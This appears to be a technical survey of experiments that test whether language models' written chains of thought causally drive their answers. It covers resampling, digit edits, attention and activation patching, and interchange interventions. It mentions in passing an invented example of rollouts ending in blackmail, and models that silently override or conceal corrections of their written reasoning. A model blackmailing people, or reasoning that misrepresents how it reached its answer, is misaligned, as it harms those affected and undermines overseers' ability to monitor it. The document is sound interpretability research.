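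Unlike a doctor, an experimenter with a language model can enforce the protocol. Whenever the unwanted content returns, the experimenter can cut the chain at that sentence, sample a different one and let the model continue. Every chain then stays in the comparison. In the invented example, the 40 hostile rollouts that mentioned survival again would lose only that sentence, and the rate of blackmail would remain at 50 per cent.

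The resilience procedure is already close to this, and if the final comparison includes the chains it repaired, the bias may be much smaller than in the example. But the procedure cuts at the closest match rather than the first, so an earlier match may remain, and the final filter would then discard the chain. Chains that reach the maximum number of rounds also drop out. And because embeddings are poor at detecting negation, the procedure may treat "My survival does not justify this" as a return of the original claim and remove it, even though it argues against blackmail.

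### When the model never writes the sentence

Resampling can supply a replacement only if the model sometimes writes one with the wanted content. Statisticians call the corresponding requirement overlap, or positivity:

0 < P(the step has the wanted content | prefix) < 1

Studies of existing text need to adjust for everything else in the text, but this conflicts with overlap because the full text determines whether the attribute is present. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) propose training a model to predict the outcome of each text with and without the attribute, then adjusting only for those two predictions. Their example is whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one.

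Resampling partly avoids the conflict, because the next step still varies by chance when the experimenter holds the whole prefix fixed. But overlap can still fail within the step. If every sampled doubt also mentions a leading zero, comparing samples cannot separate the effect of the doubt from the effect of that hint.

Often the content is merely rare. At the rates *VERS* reports, collecting 20 doubtful steps at an ordinary point would take about 230 samples on average, and collecting 20 steps without doubt just before "Wait" would take about 570. Finding none in 100 samples doesn't show that the model never writes such a step, since the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

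In other cases no number of samples will help. Many experiments, including those of Macar and colleagues, sample each token only from the most likely ones that together have 95 per cent of the probability. The model then cannot produce a sentence that requires even one token outside that set. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) makes a related distinction for existing texts, between overlap that fails in the process that produced the data, in which case nobody can identify the effect, and overlap that may only seem to fail because the researcher adjusts for too many irrelevant words.

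In the bits problem, a competent model will seldom write the changed step, "Five digits at four bits each give 19 bits", because the multiplication is wrong. The experimenter could look for another prefix after which the model states a total of 19, but that prefix probably contains a reason for the total, such as the decimal value. The experiment would then measure the effect of the total in a different situation.

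Loosening the sampling settings makes rare sentences more common, but no more natural under the model's usual settings. A sentence the model writes once in 10,000 attempts is on-policy only in a technical sense, and it could disturb the later reasoning as much as a handwritten sentence would.

### Natural and minimal replacements

Researchers disagree about which of these imperfections is worse. Macar and colleagues favour natural replacements, arguing that models respond differently to text that doesn't fit. Others make the smallest edit that changes the content. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to turn correct reasoning into reasoning that implied a wrong answer, through negations, word swaps and other small edits. GPT-5 was told to preserve the style and length and not to state the wrong answer outright. It edited each model's own reasoning separately, so the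 result stayed close to what that model had written.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises resampling for a different reason. Its method estimates how much each part of a finished chain depended on particular earlier parts. Resampling can't measure this for the original text because it replaces the rest of the chain, and it also takes a lot of compute.

Much of the disagreement disappears once two questions are separated. A natural replacement addresses the coarse question of whether it mattered that the model wrote this step. This is useful to a developer who wants to know what would happen if a monitor interrupted the model and made it try again. A minimal replacement tests whether the answer depends on a particular claim, which matters to someone reading the reasoning to understand the model.

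Neither replacement shows whether the reasoning up to that point was worth having. Bulut points out that resampling studies usually don't compare continuing from partial reasoning with starting again from the question, using the same total number of tokens. Bulut added this comparison and found only 1 case out of 178 in which the partial reasoning had value that a fresh start could not reproduce.

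The minimal question matters more for faithfulness, so the larger effects of resampled sentences are not enough reason to prefer them. But an edit that the model ignores because it makes no sense in context doesn't answer that question either.

Sometimes one experiment can satisfy both sides. The experimenter samples many candidate steps after the same prefix and looks for a pair that differs only in the target, such as "The number has 20 bits" and "The number has 19 bits". The search takes relatively little compute because it requires only the candidate steps, not complete rollouts. In the chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied, a sentence averaged about 29 tokens and a whole response about 4,200, so sampling 1,000 candidates would take about as many tokens as seven full responses. If no suitable pair turns up, the experimenter can write the missing sentence by hand, calculate the probability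 the model assigns to it, and read the rollouts for signs that the model detected something wrong.

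## Models that notice or repair an edit

An edit provides evidence about ordinary reasoning only if it meets the fifth criterion, unchanged processing, meaning that the new step affects the later text through the same process as the original step. If a false total prompts the model to recalculate, for example, the processing has changed.

### One changed digit

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, looked for this kind of change in a very simple setting. They used GPT-OSS-20B and sums of two three-digit numbers. The model's reasoning on such sums is fairly regular, so they generated 256 chains of thought in one fixed format that differed only in the numbers. For 111 + 435, the main part reads:

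111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

They then changed one digit, for example turning the second 511 into 611, and recorded which number the model predicted next. The model should continue "611 + 30 =" with 641 if it uses the edited number, or with 541 if it gets the total from somewhere else.

Across five steps, the model followed the change 39.3 per cent of the time on average. Even at the step where it only had to copy the finished sum, it followed the change only about half the time. The model often assigned some probability to both numbers, so following a step is a matter of degree.

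Kang and colleagues suspected that their own edits had reduced the model's reliance on the text, so the results may not mean that the model mostly ignores its written arithmetic. They tested this suspicion mainly on the second addition (511 + 30 in the example), where the model followed the change only 21.1 per cent of the time.

### Attention patterns from unedited runs

An attention head's pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each token draws from each earlier one. If the model responds to an edited number by drawing less from it, imposing the usual weights should restore the number's influence.

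Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from 20 other, unedited sums and imposed each on the 256 edited chains. The model then followed the changed number 73.3 per cent of the time, up from 21.1 per cent. Any pattern from another sum might disturb the model, so they also tried patterns from edited versions of the 20 sums. With those, the model followed the change only 14.7 per cent of the time.

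The control makes this strong evidence that a plain text edit can greatly understate how much a model ordinarily relies on a step. But 73.3 per cent is not an exact measure of that reliance, because borrowed patterns can also disrupt the model. At the step where the chain first states the final sum, both kinds of pattern made the model follow the change less often than the text edit alone. At the first addition, patterns from edited runs often led to numbers that were neither the old total nor the new one.

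Another experiment used activation patching, which replaces a model's internal vectors at chosen positions with those from another run, in this case on a sum for which the changed number was correct. The model mostly followed the change when the researchers patched the number's vector in a single layer between 5 and 19, but mostly gave the original total when they patched an earlier or later layer.

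They propose that the first few layers mark the edited number as doubtful and later layers then use it less. A patch in the middle layers comes after this marking, while one in the last layers comes too late to affect the next number. This explanation fits the results, but a vector from the middle of another run may contain part of the next addition as well as the number, which would push the model towards the new total in an unusual way. The attention experiment avoids this problem because the changed number enters through the text.

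Kang and colleagues also subtracted a "doubt" vector, which earlier work had found to control how often models backtrack. This raised the rate at which models followed the edit from 21.1 to 56.6 per cent, while subtracting random vectors had no effect. However, they consider the result inconclusive because the average difference between edited and unedited runs was almost unrelated to the doubt vector.

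### Two copies of one number

Changing the second 511 to 611 leaves the first one in place, so the text reads "511, 611 + 30". The edit therefore also introduces a conflict between the two numbers, which the experimenter could have avoided. Kang and colleagues tested this by changing each copy separately and then both together.

| Copies of the running total changed | Model follows the change |
|---|---|
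| **First only** | 9.4% |
| **Second only** | 21.1% |
| **Both** | 100% |

If the two effects added up, changing both copies would produce a rate of 30.5 per cent, but the actual rate is more than three times that. Similarly, at the end of the chain, changing only the last statement of the sum never changed the answer given to the user, but changing the last two statements changed it 99.2 per cent of the time.

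When a model has redundant pathways, the same information can reach the answer by more than one route. A step can then look unused even when the model uses it, because changing one route leaves the other intact. Testing the steps one at a time doesn't help, since each would look unimportant. Geneticists have the same difficulty when a gene has a backup, and Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which components inside a model took over when researchers disabled the usual ones.

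There also seems to be a third route. When the copies disagreed, the model followed the changed copy in only a minority of cases, whichever one was changed. Something else must usually have favoured the original total, and Kang and colleagues think the model calculated that total from the numbers in the question.

An experimenter can deal with redundancy by changing every copy, or by disturbing the alternatives and then testing the step. Zhao and colleagues do the latter, measuring a step's effect with the numbers in the earlier steps also altered. This can reveal a redundant step's influence, but it also makes the text stranger.

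Unusual text can itself affect whether a model recovers from an edit. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed a number in the reasoning of three older models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B) on word problems and counted how often the models still reached the right answer. Replacing ten characters of the preceding text with random ones made all three models recover more often. A method that garbles the context to remove one pathway may therefore strengthen another.

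Changing both copies is cleaner, although "111 + 400 = 611" is still false. The perfect score suggests that in this task a conflict between two copies disrupts the model more than a wrong addition does. But the model only had to fill in the next number in a fixed text, so it could not point out the error.

### Four ways to continue

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model write freely after an edit. They edited each of the 256 chains at 12 positions, which gave 3,072 continuations. Two people sorted 60 of these into four kinds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the whole set.

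| Kind | What the model does | People (60) | Claude (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correction** | Points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| **Following through** | Carries the error into a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| **Recovery** | Adds a step that cancels the error, without first admitting it | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| **Override** | Calculates with the error, then states the right sum anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

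In one recovery, the model had to add 252 and 175, and the edit had put 500 where 100 belonged. The model continued with "− 325", which brings the total back to the correct 427. In an override, the model's arithmetic came to 601, but it gave the sum as 901 in the next sentence.

The 60 continuations come from only five sums, so the larger set gives more reliable frequencies, even though the language model's labels are less accurate.

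Kang and colleagues regard correction and following through as signs that the model uses its written steps. Recovery and override suggest that it already had the answer and adjusted the text to fit. In the larger set, about 88 per cent of the continuations ended in the right answer, and in three quarters of those the model explicitly responded to the edit, so looking only at the answers might understate how much the edited steps mattered. Kang and colleagues point out that even a correction is ambiguous, because the model may have compared the edited number with an answer it had already computed instead of checking the addition.

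Models sometimes repair an error without showing the correction in their reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into reasoning about school mathematics problems. In 55 to 78 per cent of cases, three models in the DeepSeek-R1 family finished their reasoning with a wrong result and then gave the user the right answer. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6 per cent of cases, while a fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected it openly in 42.7 per cent.

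Without an inserted error, at most 1.9 per cent of runs reached a right answer after wrong reasoning. Phan and colleagues infer that the ability to recover from wrong reasoning is nearly absent when reasoning is unedited. But comparing this rate with the rate after inserted errors exaggerates the difference, because unedited reasoning was seldom wrong. Among the unedited runs with wrong reasoning, 5 to 11 per cent reached the right answer, calculated from their figures. Those errors also occurred on problems that were hard for the model, while the inserted ones were mostly on problems it could solve.

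This difference in difficulty affects any experiment that uses inserted mistakes. A model's own mistakes are likely to be harder for it to detect because they are the ones it failed to avoid. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) provides some support for this. Models trained on toy tasks to correct inserted errors learned to do so reliably but did not get better at correcting their own.

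### What makes repair more likely

Models repair conspicuous edits more often than subtle ones. In the experiments by Yee and colleagues, all three models recovered more often when a number was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. The larger error led GPT-4 to make more open corrections and fewer silent ones, while the other two models mainly made more silent ones. GPT-4 was least likely to recover when the wrong number appeared twice, which agrees with the finding about two copies.

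Whether a model corrects an error can also depend on where the error appears in the conversation. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model corrects the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 in the user's message but not at the end of its own answer.

Models also differ greatly in how well they repair altered reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that altered reasoning reduced success rates by an average of 78.1 per cent in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7 per cent in larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 recovered much better, whether the altered reasoning was its own or another model's. R1 may simply be better at fixing mistakes, but someone using a naive faithfulness test would conclude that the small models depend on their reasoning and R1 does not.

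### Whether repair spoils the measurement

Whether to count repair as part of an edit's effect depends on the question. A developer who wants to know what happens when a mistake gets into the reasoning should count it, since the model would also repair such mistakes in use. Repair should not count in a test of whether the original answer depended on the original step, because the original run contained nothing to repair.

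The overall rate of following confuses the two. Suppose that a model repairs a share r of the edited chains and that, when it doesn't repair, it follows the changed step with probability f. Then

rate of following = (1 − r) × f

The rate is 20 per cent with r = 0.8 and f = 1, and also with r = 0 and f = 0.2. The first model relies on the step completely unless something looks wrong, while the second hardly uses it.

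Discarding the rollouts that contain a repair may bias the estimate of f, because it selects on something that happens after the edit. The remaining chains may be those in which the model was relying most heavily on the text. Forcing an immediate answer prevents only written repair. The 21.1 per cent rate in the addition task came from a test that left no room for writing, so the model must have compensated internally.

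It is better to make repair less likely by changing every copy of a number and keeping the change small. Imposing attention patterns also lets experimenters report the result with and without repair.

Checking is a normal part of reasoning. In the bits problem, the model wrote a total of 20, found its own mistake and corrected the total to 19, so an experiment that suppressed all checking would misrepresent how it reached that answer. Comparing edited rollouts with unedited ones largely separates normal checking from checking caused by the edit. If the model rechecks the step in 30 per cent of the rollouts from the original sentence and 80 per cent of those from the edited one, the edit is responsible for the extra 50 percentage points. The same comparison would help to interpret the rise in expressions of doubt that von Recum and colleagues found after most of their interventions.

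### Asking models whether someone edited their reasoning

If models respond so strongly to edits, one might expect them to be good at reporting them. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues found that they are not. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on science, general knowledge and competition mathematics questions. There were six kinds of edit:

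- inserting an irrelevant step
- deleting a step
- deleting the second half of the chain
- paraphrasing a step
- paraphrasing the whole text
- substituting another model's chain

In the main experiments, the researchers edited half of the chains, warned the models that a chain might have been edited, and asked them whether it had. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50 per cent expected by chance, and the difference was often not statistically significant. The models often failed to report an edit even when half the chain had been removed. Without a warning, they performed at chance level. They judged other models' reasoning about as well as their own, so they seem to have relied on general signs of oddity rather than recognising their own writing.

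The researchers also told the models how a step had changed and asked them to find it. For paraphrased and deleted steps, accuracy on the general knowledge questions was in the low single digits. For an inserted step, it ranged from 42.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.5 per cent for Qwen3-235B. But the inserted step was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which stands out in a chemistry problem. When the researchers instead inserted a relevant sentence that didn't follow from the text, the models' accuracy at detecting an edit fell below chance.

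Informal experiments by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues in 2025 had produced similar results. According to Napa and colleagues' summary, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted instructions or affected decisions.

### Processing an edit without reporting it

These results seem to conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Napa and colleagues asked for a report, while Kang and colleagues measured how the model used the edited step. Neither group did both. The edits also differed, since none of the six kinds was a single changed digit.

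A model can also detect an error without attributing it to anyone else. When GPT-OSS-20B writes "Wait" after an edited sum and redoes the addition, it treats the error as its own mistake. This violates the fifth criterion whether or not the model detects that someone has tampered with the text.

The best direct evidence that models can report an edit without reacting to it, and vice versa, is from Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred small independent games or blockbusters, and inserted text that argued for one of the options. They recorded whether the model departed from the inserted position and whether, in a follow-up question, it identified the text as not its own. Across models and types of insertion, the correlation between the two abilities was only 0.08.

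Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6 per cent of insertions that argued against its usual preference. In about half of those cases, it later said that the inserted text was its own. Rewriting the reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to report the edit but had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference.

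A model may return to a preference after an edit simply because the preference is strong, so resistance does not prove that the model's processing changed. Open models were poor at reporting edits, but Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, identified 95 per cent of the altered reasoning with the most effective prompting.

Errors that a model makes on its own show a similar gap between its internal activations and its output. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations to predict whether its reasoning was correct, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence was only slightly higher for correct reasoning (4.87 out of 5) than for wrong reasoning (4.55). But the researchers could not use the probe's signal to fix the errors, so an internal difference does not by itself show that the model treats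 a wrong step differently.

A model that detects an error may still be unable to repair it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models solved fewer than 40 per cent of problems even when given the error's location.

### Testing both in one model

One experiment could settle how far a model's reports reveal changes in its processing. GPT-OSS-20B would be a good choice because the addition task already works with it. The experimenter would prepare several versions of each chain, including one untouched, one with a single copy of a number changed, one with every copy changed, and others with small and large changes. Keeping the number of tokens the same would let the experimenter line up attention patterns from unedited runs with the edited text.

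Each edited chain would then go through two separate tests, so that asking the model about an edit could not influence its arithmetic. The first would measure how often the model follows the changed number, with and without the imposed patterns. The difference between the two rates is an estimate of how much the edit altered the processing. For the second addition in the existing data, the difference is 73.3 − 21.1 = 52.2 percentage points.

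In the second test, the experimenter would ask the model whether anyone had edited its reasoning and, in a fresh copy, whether the reasoning contained an error. The model's answers on the unedited chains would give its false-alarm rate. Asking both questions would distinguish noticing an edit from noticing a mistake.

If the gap nearly disappeared in chains that the model judged to be unedited and free of errors, experimenters could easily check an edit by asking the model about it. If a gap of about 50 points remained in those chains, the model's answers would be useless for this purpose, and experimenters would have to measure its processing directly.

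## Edits with a predicted result, in text and in activations

Most replacement experiments count any change in the answer as an effect. In a stricter test, the experimenter works out beforehand which answer the new step implies and counts only that answer. An edit that merely disrupts a model can produce a wrong answer, but there are usually many wrong answers and only one follows from the edit. If a disrupted model picked at random among 50 wrong answers, it would give the predicted one 2 per cent of the time.

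The predicted answer must also be one the model wouldn't give without the edit. In the bits problem, if we change the stated total from 20 to 19, the predicted answer is 19, but the model often reaches 19 by finding its own mistake. Changing the total to 23 would be a better test, because little besides the edited step would lead to that number. An answer of 23 would be good evidence that the model used the new total. Any other answer would be harder to interpret, since the model may have repaired the step or made a mistake later.

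A test without a predicted result can't show that a model used a particular claim. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced a very small model's activations at the reasoning tokens with those from a run without reasoning, and measured how much less likely the reference answer became. To allow for general damage, they subtracted the drop caused by patching the same number of other tokens. The score was zero for four of their eight prompts, and they conclude that answers often bypass the reasoning. But even a high score would show only that the activations at those tokens affected the answer, not that the model relied on the claims they expressed.

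### Interchange interventions

The idea of a predicted result comes from research on the inner workings of neural networks. A researcher writes a simple program that might describe how a network solves a task, changes an intermediate value in both, and checks whether their outputs still agree. If they do, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description with the same causal structure. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory.

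The usual way to change the value is an interchange intervention. Suppose the program adds three numbers by computing S = x + y and then S + z. For 1 + 2 + 3, S is 3 and the answer is 6, and for 4 + 5 + 6, S is 9 and the answer is 15. If the researcher puts S = 9 into the first sum, the program returns 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the part of the network that supposedly holds S from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network also returns 12. Neither original run gave that answer, so damaging the network or copying over the second run's answer is unlikely to produce it.

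Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the two outputs agree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it as its measure of faithfulness. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the program is an exact abstraction at 100 per cent and an approximate one below that.

*Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* (Tan, 2023) applied this approach to written reasoning. Finding where a network stores S can take a long search, but a chain of thought contains its intermediate values as text, so an experimenter can edit them directly. In one problem, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 scattered ones. The model wrote 6 × 20 = 120 and then 120 + 67 = 187. Tan changed the 120 to 206, which should make the answer 206 + 67 = 273, and the model gave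 273.

Tan tested three commercial models on 27 problems that all three had solved with fully correct reasoning, trying up to ten new values for each number. On average, edits to intermediate results produced the predicted answer in 60.3 per cent of cases for GPT-3.5, 66.3 per cent for Cohere's Command and 80.3 per cent for Google's PaLM Bison. If the models had ignored their written steps, these rates would have been close to zero.

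GPT-3.5 gave the predicted answer much more often when Tan changed a number in the question (94.8 per cent) than when Tan edited a written step, while the other two models showed almost no difference. Changing the question leaves the arithmetic consistent, but an edited step such as 6 × 20 = 206 is plainly false. GPT-3.5 sometimes pointed out the mistake and corrected it, and sometimes ignored the edit. Tan infers that some process independent of the written steps also contributes to its answers. This is plausible, but the low rate for edited steps partly reflects how readily GPT-3.5 repairs false arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the model relies less than the others on correct steps.

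An edit that doesn't produce the predicted result can also reveal a shortcut. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model to multiply four-digit numbers digit by digit, then changed one number in its working. In one case, changing a carried digit from 2 to 4 made the model write 8493 × 7 = 59,471 instead of 59,451, as a simulation predicted. But when the multiplication was by 1, the model tended to copy the other number and ignore the digits it had just written. Such shortcuts caused more misses than any other type of error.

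### The same step changed in text and in activations

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with activation patching on the same reasoning steps, with a predicted answer for each.

Their problems are chains of lookups. The prompt lists facts about entities with invented names, so a model can't know the answers from training. The question gives a starting entity and two to six relations to follow in order. In a made-up example with two lookups, the facts are that the keeper of Blen is Dorvu and the rival of Dorvu is Maspit. Asked for the rival of Blen's keeper, the model should write "Dorvu" as its first step and "Maspit" as its second.

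For every step, the researchers wrote a counterfactual prompt in which one changed fact leads to a different entity. In the example, the keeper of Blen might become Tolka. The original prompt already includes the fact that the rival of Tolka is Rinsel, so a model that follows the changed step should answer "Rinsel". The 50 problems of each length gave 1,000 counterfactuals, and a program checked all the answers.

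The researchers used two small open-weight models and kept only runs with a correct answer in the required format. This left 224 of 250 runs for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. They patched a step as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and record one layer's vectors at the tokens that name the new entity.
2. Return to the original run and substitute these vectors at the tokens that name the old entity.
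3. Let the model continue, and check whether it gives the predicted answer.

After the activation edit, the text still shows the old name. For the text edit, the researchers replaced the name itself, discarded everything after the edited step and let the model continue.

| What the researchers changed (Qwen3-4B) | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| **The step's activations, layer 8 of 36** | 76.9% |
| **Activations at a random position instead** | 11.3% |
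| **Activations of the fact in the prompt** | 83% |
| **Activations after the answer** | 0% |
| **The step's text** | 88.2% |

The random-position control shows that general damage can't explain most of the hits. Damage may not even account for all of the control's 11.3 per cent, since the substituted vectors carry information about the new entity wherever they are placed. In another control, the researchers patched in an entity that came from a different problem and wasn't mentioned in the prompt. The model gave that entity as its answer in only 1 to 15 per cent of cases, so it wasn't simply repeating whatever name they inserted.

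Patching had no effect from layer 20 onwards. By then, the later tokens have presumably taken what they need from the step.

In Qwen3-4B, patching succeeded in 75 to 79 per cent of cases at every chain length. Text editing's success rate was 20.2 points higher on chains of two lookups and 6.6 points higher on chains of six, so it must have fallen from at least 95 per cent to at most 86. In Qwen3-1.7B, patching succeeded in 54.8 per cent of cases overall and text editing in 67.6 per cent. Patching's success rate fell from 68.4 per cent on the shortest chains to 29.7 per cent on the longest. Text editing's rate was higher but declined similarly.

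Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the smaller model's reasoning turns into narration as problems get harder. Some of the decline could come from mistakes made after the edit, since the model has to complete the remaining lookups along a new path, and fewer than half of its original runs were usable.

### Does text editing overstate faithfulness?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested reasoning steps in Qwen3-4B with both a text edit and an activation patch. The model gave the predicted answer only after the text edit for 111 steps, and only after the patch for 14. They take this to mean that text editing overstates faithfulness, and recommend treating scores from text edits as upper bounds. They suggest that after a text edit, the model may just be re-reading a transcript that the edit has made inconsistent.

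The experiment doesn't establish this. A model uses a written step by reading it, so a model that reads an edited step and follows it to the implied answer is behaving as a faithful model should. The patch may instead have changed only part of the step. It replaces the vectors in one layer, but later tokens also draw on the step in the layers below, where the vectors still represent the old entity. If the two names differ in length, part of the old name can remain in the patched layer too.

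The control with the fact in the prompt supports this alternative. That patch failed in 17 per cent of cases, even though the researchers applied it before the model had written any reasoning. They treat its 83 per cent success rate as the upper limit for patching, and text editing exceeded it by five points. The limit therefore seems to come from the patching method, which could account for most of the step patches' failures. (They report that the step patches reached about 96 per cent of the limit, although 76.9 divided by 83 is 93 per cent.) Incomplete patching doesn't obviously explain why only text editing became less effective on longer chains, but neither does re-reading.

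Other experiments show how much an incomplete patch can miss. *SCIT* (2026) tests models that reason in vectors instead of words. In one model, replacing only the stored vectors that later computation draws on produced the predicted answer 63.6 per cent of the time. Also replacing the current hidden state raised this to 99.2 per cent. In another model, replacing the stored vectors alone produced the predicted answer 97.8 per cent of the time.

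The influence of a sentence can also spread well beyond its own tokens. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models whether the author of a story was in the wrong, with and without the user suggesting that the author was. Patching both the final question and filler tokens, such as spaces and punctuation, recovered only 16 to 19 per cent of the suggestion's effect on the models' next-token probabilities.

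In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) found a similar contrast between text and activations in a model that answers questions about images. Qwen3.5-9B correctly reported the starting arrangement in 100 of 160 sequences, but in 50 of those failed to work out how a series of changes would affect it. Stating the arrangement in the prompt fixed all 50 failures, while injecting the information into the activations at the places they tried did not have the same benefit.

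Text edits don't always give an upper bound either. In Kang and colleagues' addition task, GPT-OSS-20B followed a changed number far more often when the researchers also imposed attention patterns from unedited runs.

Patching every layer at the step's tokens would largely settle the question. Later tokens can draw on the step only through those vectors, so nothing of the old name would remain there. If the success rate rose to about 88 per cent, incomplete patching would explain the gap. If it stayed near 77, text editing would have some additional effect, perhaps because the edited name contradicts a fact in the prompt. Another useful test would be the reverse patch, which edits the name in the text and restores the original vectors in one layer. If the model still often followed the new name, that would show that one layer doesn't carry all the information about the name. An easier first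 check, which needs no new runs, is to compare the two methods only on names with the same number of tokens.

### Rubrics, traces and invented predicates

A target is easier to define when the reasoning has a fixed structure. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a model fills in a structure and a simple rule turns it into a decision. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each item in a rubric true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In a published example, the model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of those items to false and left the student's answer unchanged, the model gave 6, as the rule requires.

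They tested 12 open-weight models on this and three other tasks: checking claims through yes-or-no questions, checking statements against tables, and tracing variables through short computer programs. They first measured how often a model's decision followed from its own structure. When they also required the decision to follow from the edited structure, the score fell by roughly 20 points on average in three of the four tasks.

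Results vary widely around these averages. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, gave the implied grade after 83 per cent of rubric edits but the implied output after only 17 per cent of edits to program traces. The code and its input are still in the prompt, so a capable model can run the program itself and ignore the trace. Grading without the rubric is harder, because the grade is a count of the rubric's items.

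Somov and colleagues also had models pass the structure to a tool that applied the rule. This nearly eliminated the drop in most cases, and they conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty applying the rule. But the tool makes the test easier to pass, since the model only has to copy the edited structure into the tool's input. A high score then shows that edits can change the whole system's output, but not that the model's own judgement depends on the structure.

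The standard prompt didn't tell the models to trust an edited structure over the original input, so some may have treated the edit as an error. Adding a strong instruction to trust the edited structure raised Qwen3-8B's score from 52 to 63 per cent on rubrics, but lowered it from 31 to 21 per cent on claims. Confusion about which to trust can therefore explain only part of the problem.

Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, uses logic puzzles about invented categories, such as "bonkuses are bunkuses". The edit changes a premise in the question, not a reasoning step, by replacing a category with a new, meaningless symbol such as "zqbonkus". GPT-4o then solves the puzzle again, and a program checks whether each step's conclusion has changed. As a control, Nakamura also rewords the premise without changing its logic.

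The puzzles come with proofs that show which premises each step depends on. Across 50 puzzles, 79 per cent of the dependencies the method detected were real, and it detected 82 per cent of the real ones, for an F1 score of 0.806. These figures leave out the roughly one in ten comparisons that the program could not parse.

All the missed dependencies involved edits that should leave the conclusion unchanged. For example, "Stella is a bonkus" and "bonkuses are bunkuses" imply that Stella is a bunkus, and she still is if someone renames "bonkus" in both premises. Nakamura calls such cases "right answer, wrong reasoning" and finds at least one in 66 per cent of the correctly solved puzzles, but acknowledges that they fall in a blind spot of the method. The label is misleading, because a perfect reasoner would also reach the same conclusion after the edit. The test checks for any change in the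 conclusion, but the predicted result of this edit is no change. To find out whether the step depends on the premise about Stella, an experimenter needs an edit whose predicted result is a different conclusion, such as making Stella a member of another category.

### Activations outside their normal range

Patching can also put a model into an internal state that no text would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which the natural vectors for a category are all those at most 1 from the origin, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore not a natural vector. They also examined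 three common ways of changing activations, and all three produced vectors outside the natural distribution.

Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies a vector h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a change v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the layer's output stays the same. Other departures activate parts of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues constructed a tiny network in which a patch produced the expected answer only by switching on a unit that is off for every natural input. In a different context, the same patch could lead to an unexpected third answer. A predicted result is therefore not proof that the network reached it in the normal way.

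Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patches are less prone to this problem than the patch in the circle example, because they transfer whole vectors from a real run. But the vectors come from a run with a changed fact and enter a run with the original fact, and that combination may be abnormal. The mismatch could also have caused some of their misses.

Some methods learn which directions in a vector represent a variable. Grant and colleagues propose training these methods to keep each patched vector close to the average of natural vectors with the intended values. On synthetic data, this reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, compared with training only on the network's outputs, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The method also transferred better to new categories. They warn that smaller departures from the natural distribution can still activate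 hidden pathways, and recommend reporting these departures and testing each patch in several contexts.

Other researchers check their patches against natural variation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), patched vectors had cosines above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within about 10 per cent of them, differences that are normal for that model. Patches at the next token differed from the originals by about as much but affected the model's stated confidence very differently, so abnormality alone can't explain the effect. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* includes a similar control, which pushes activations in random directions to see whether answers flip as often.

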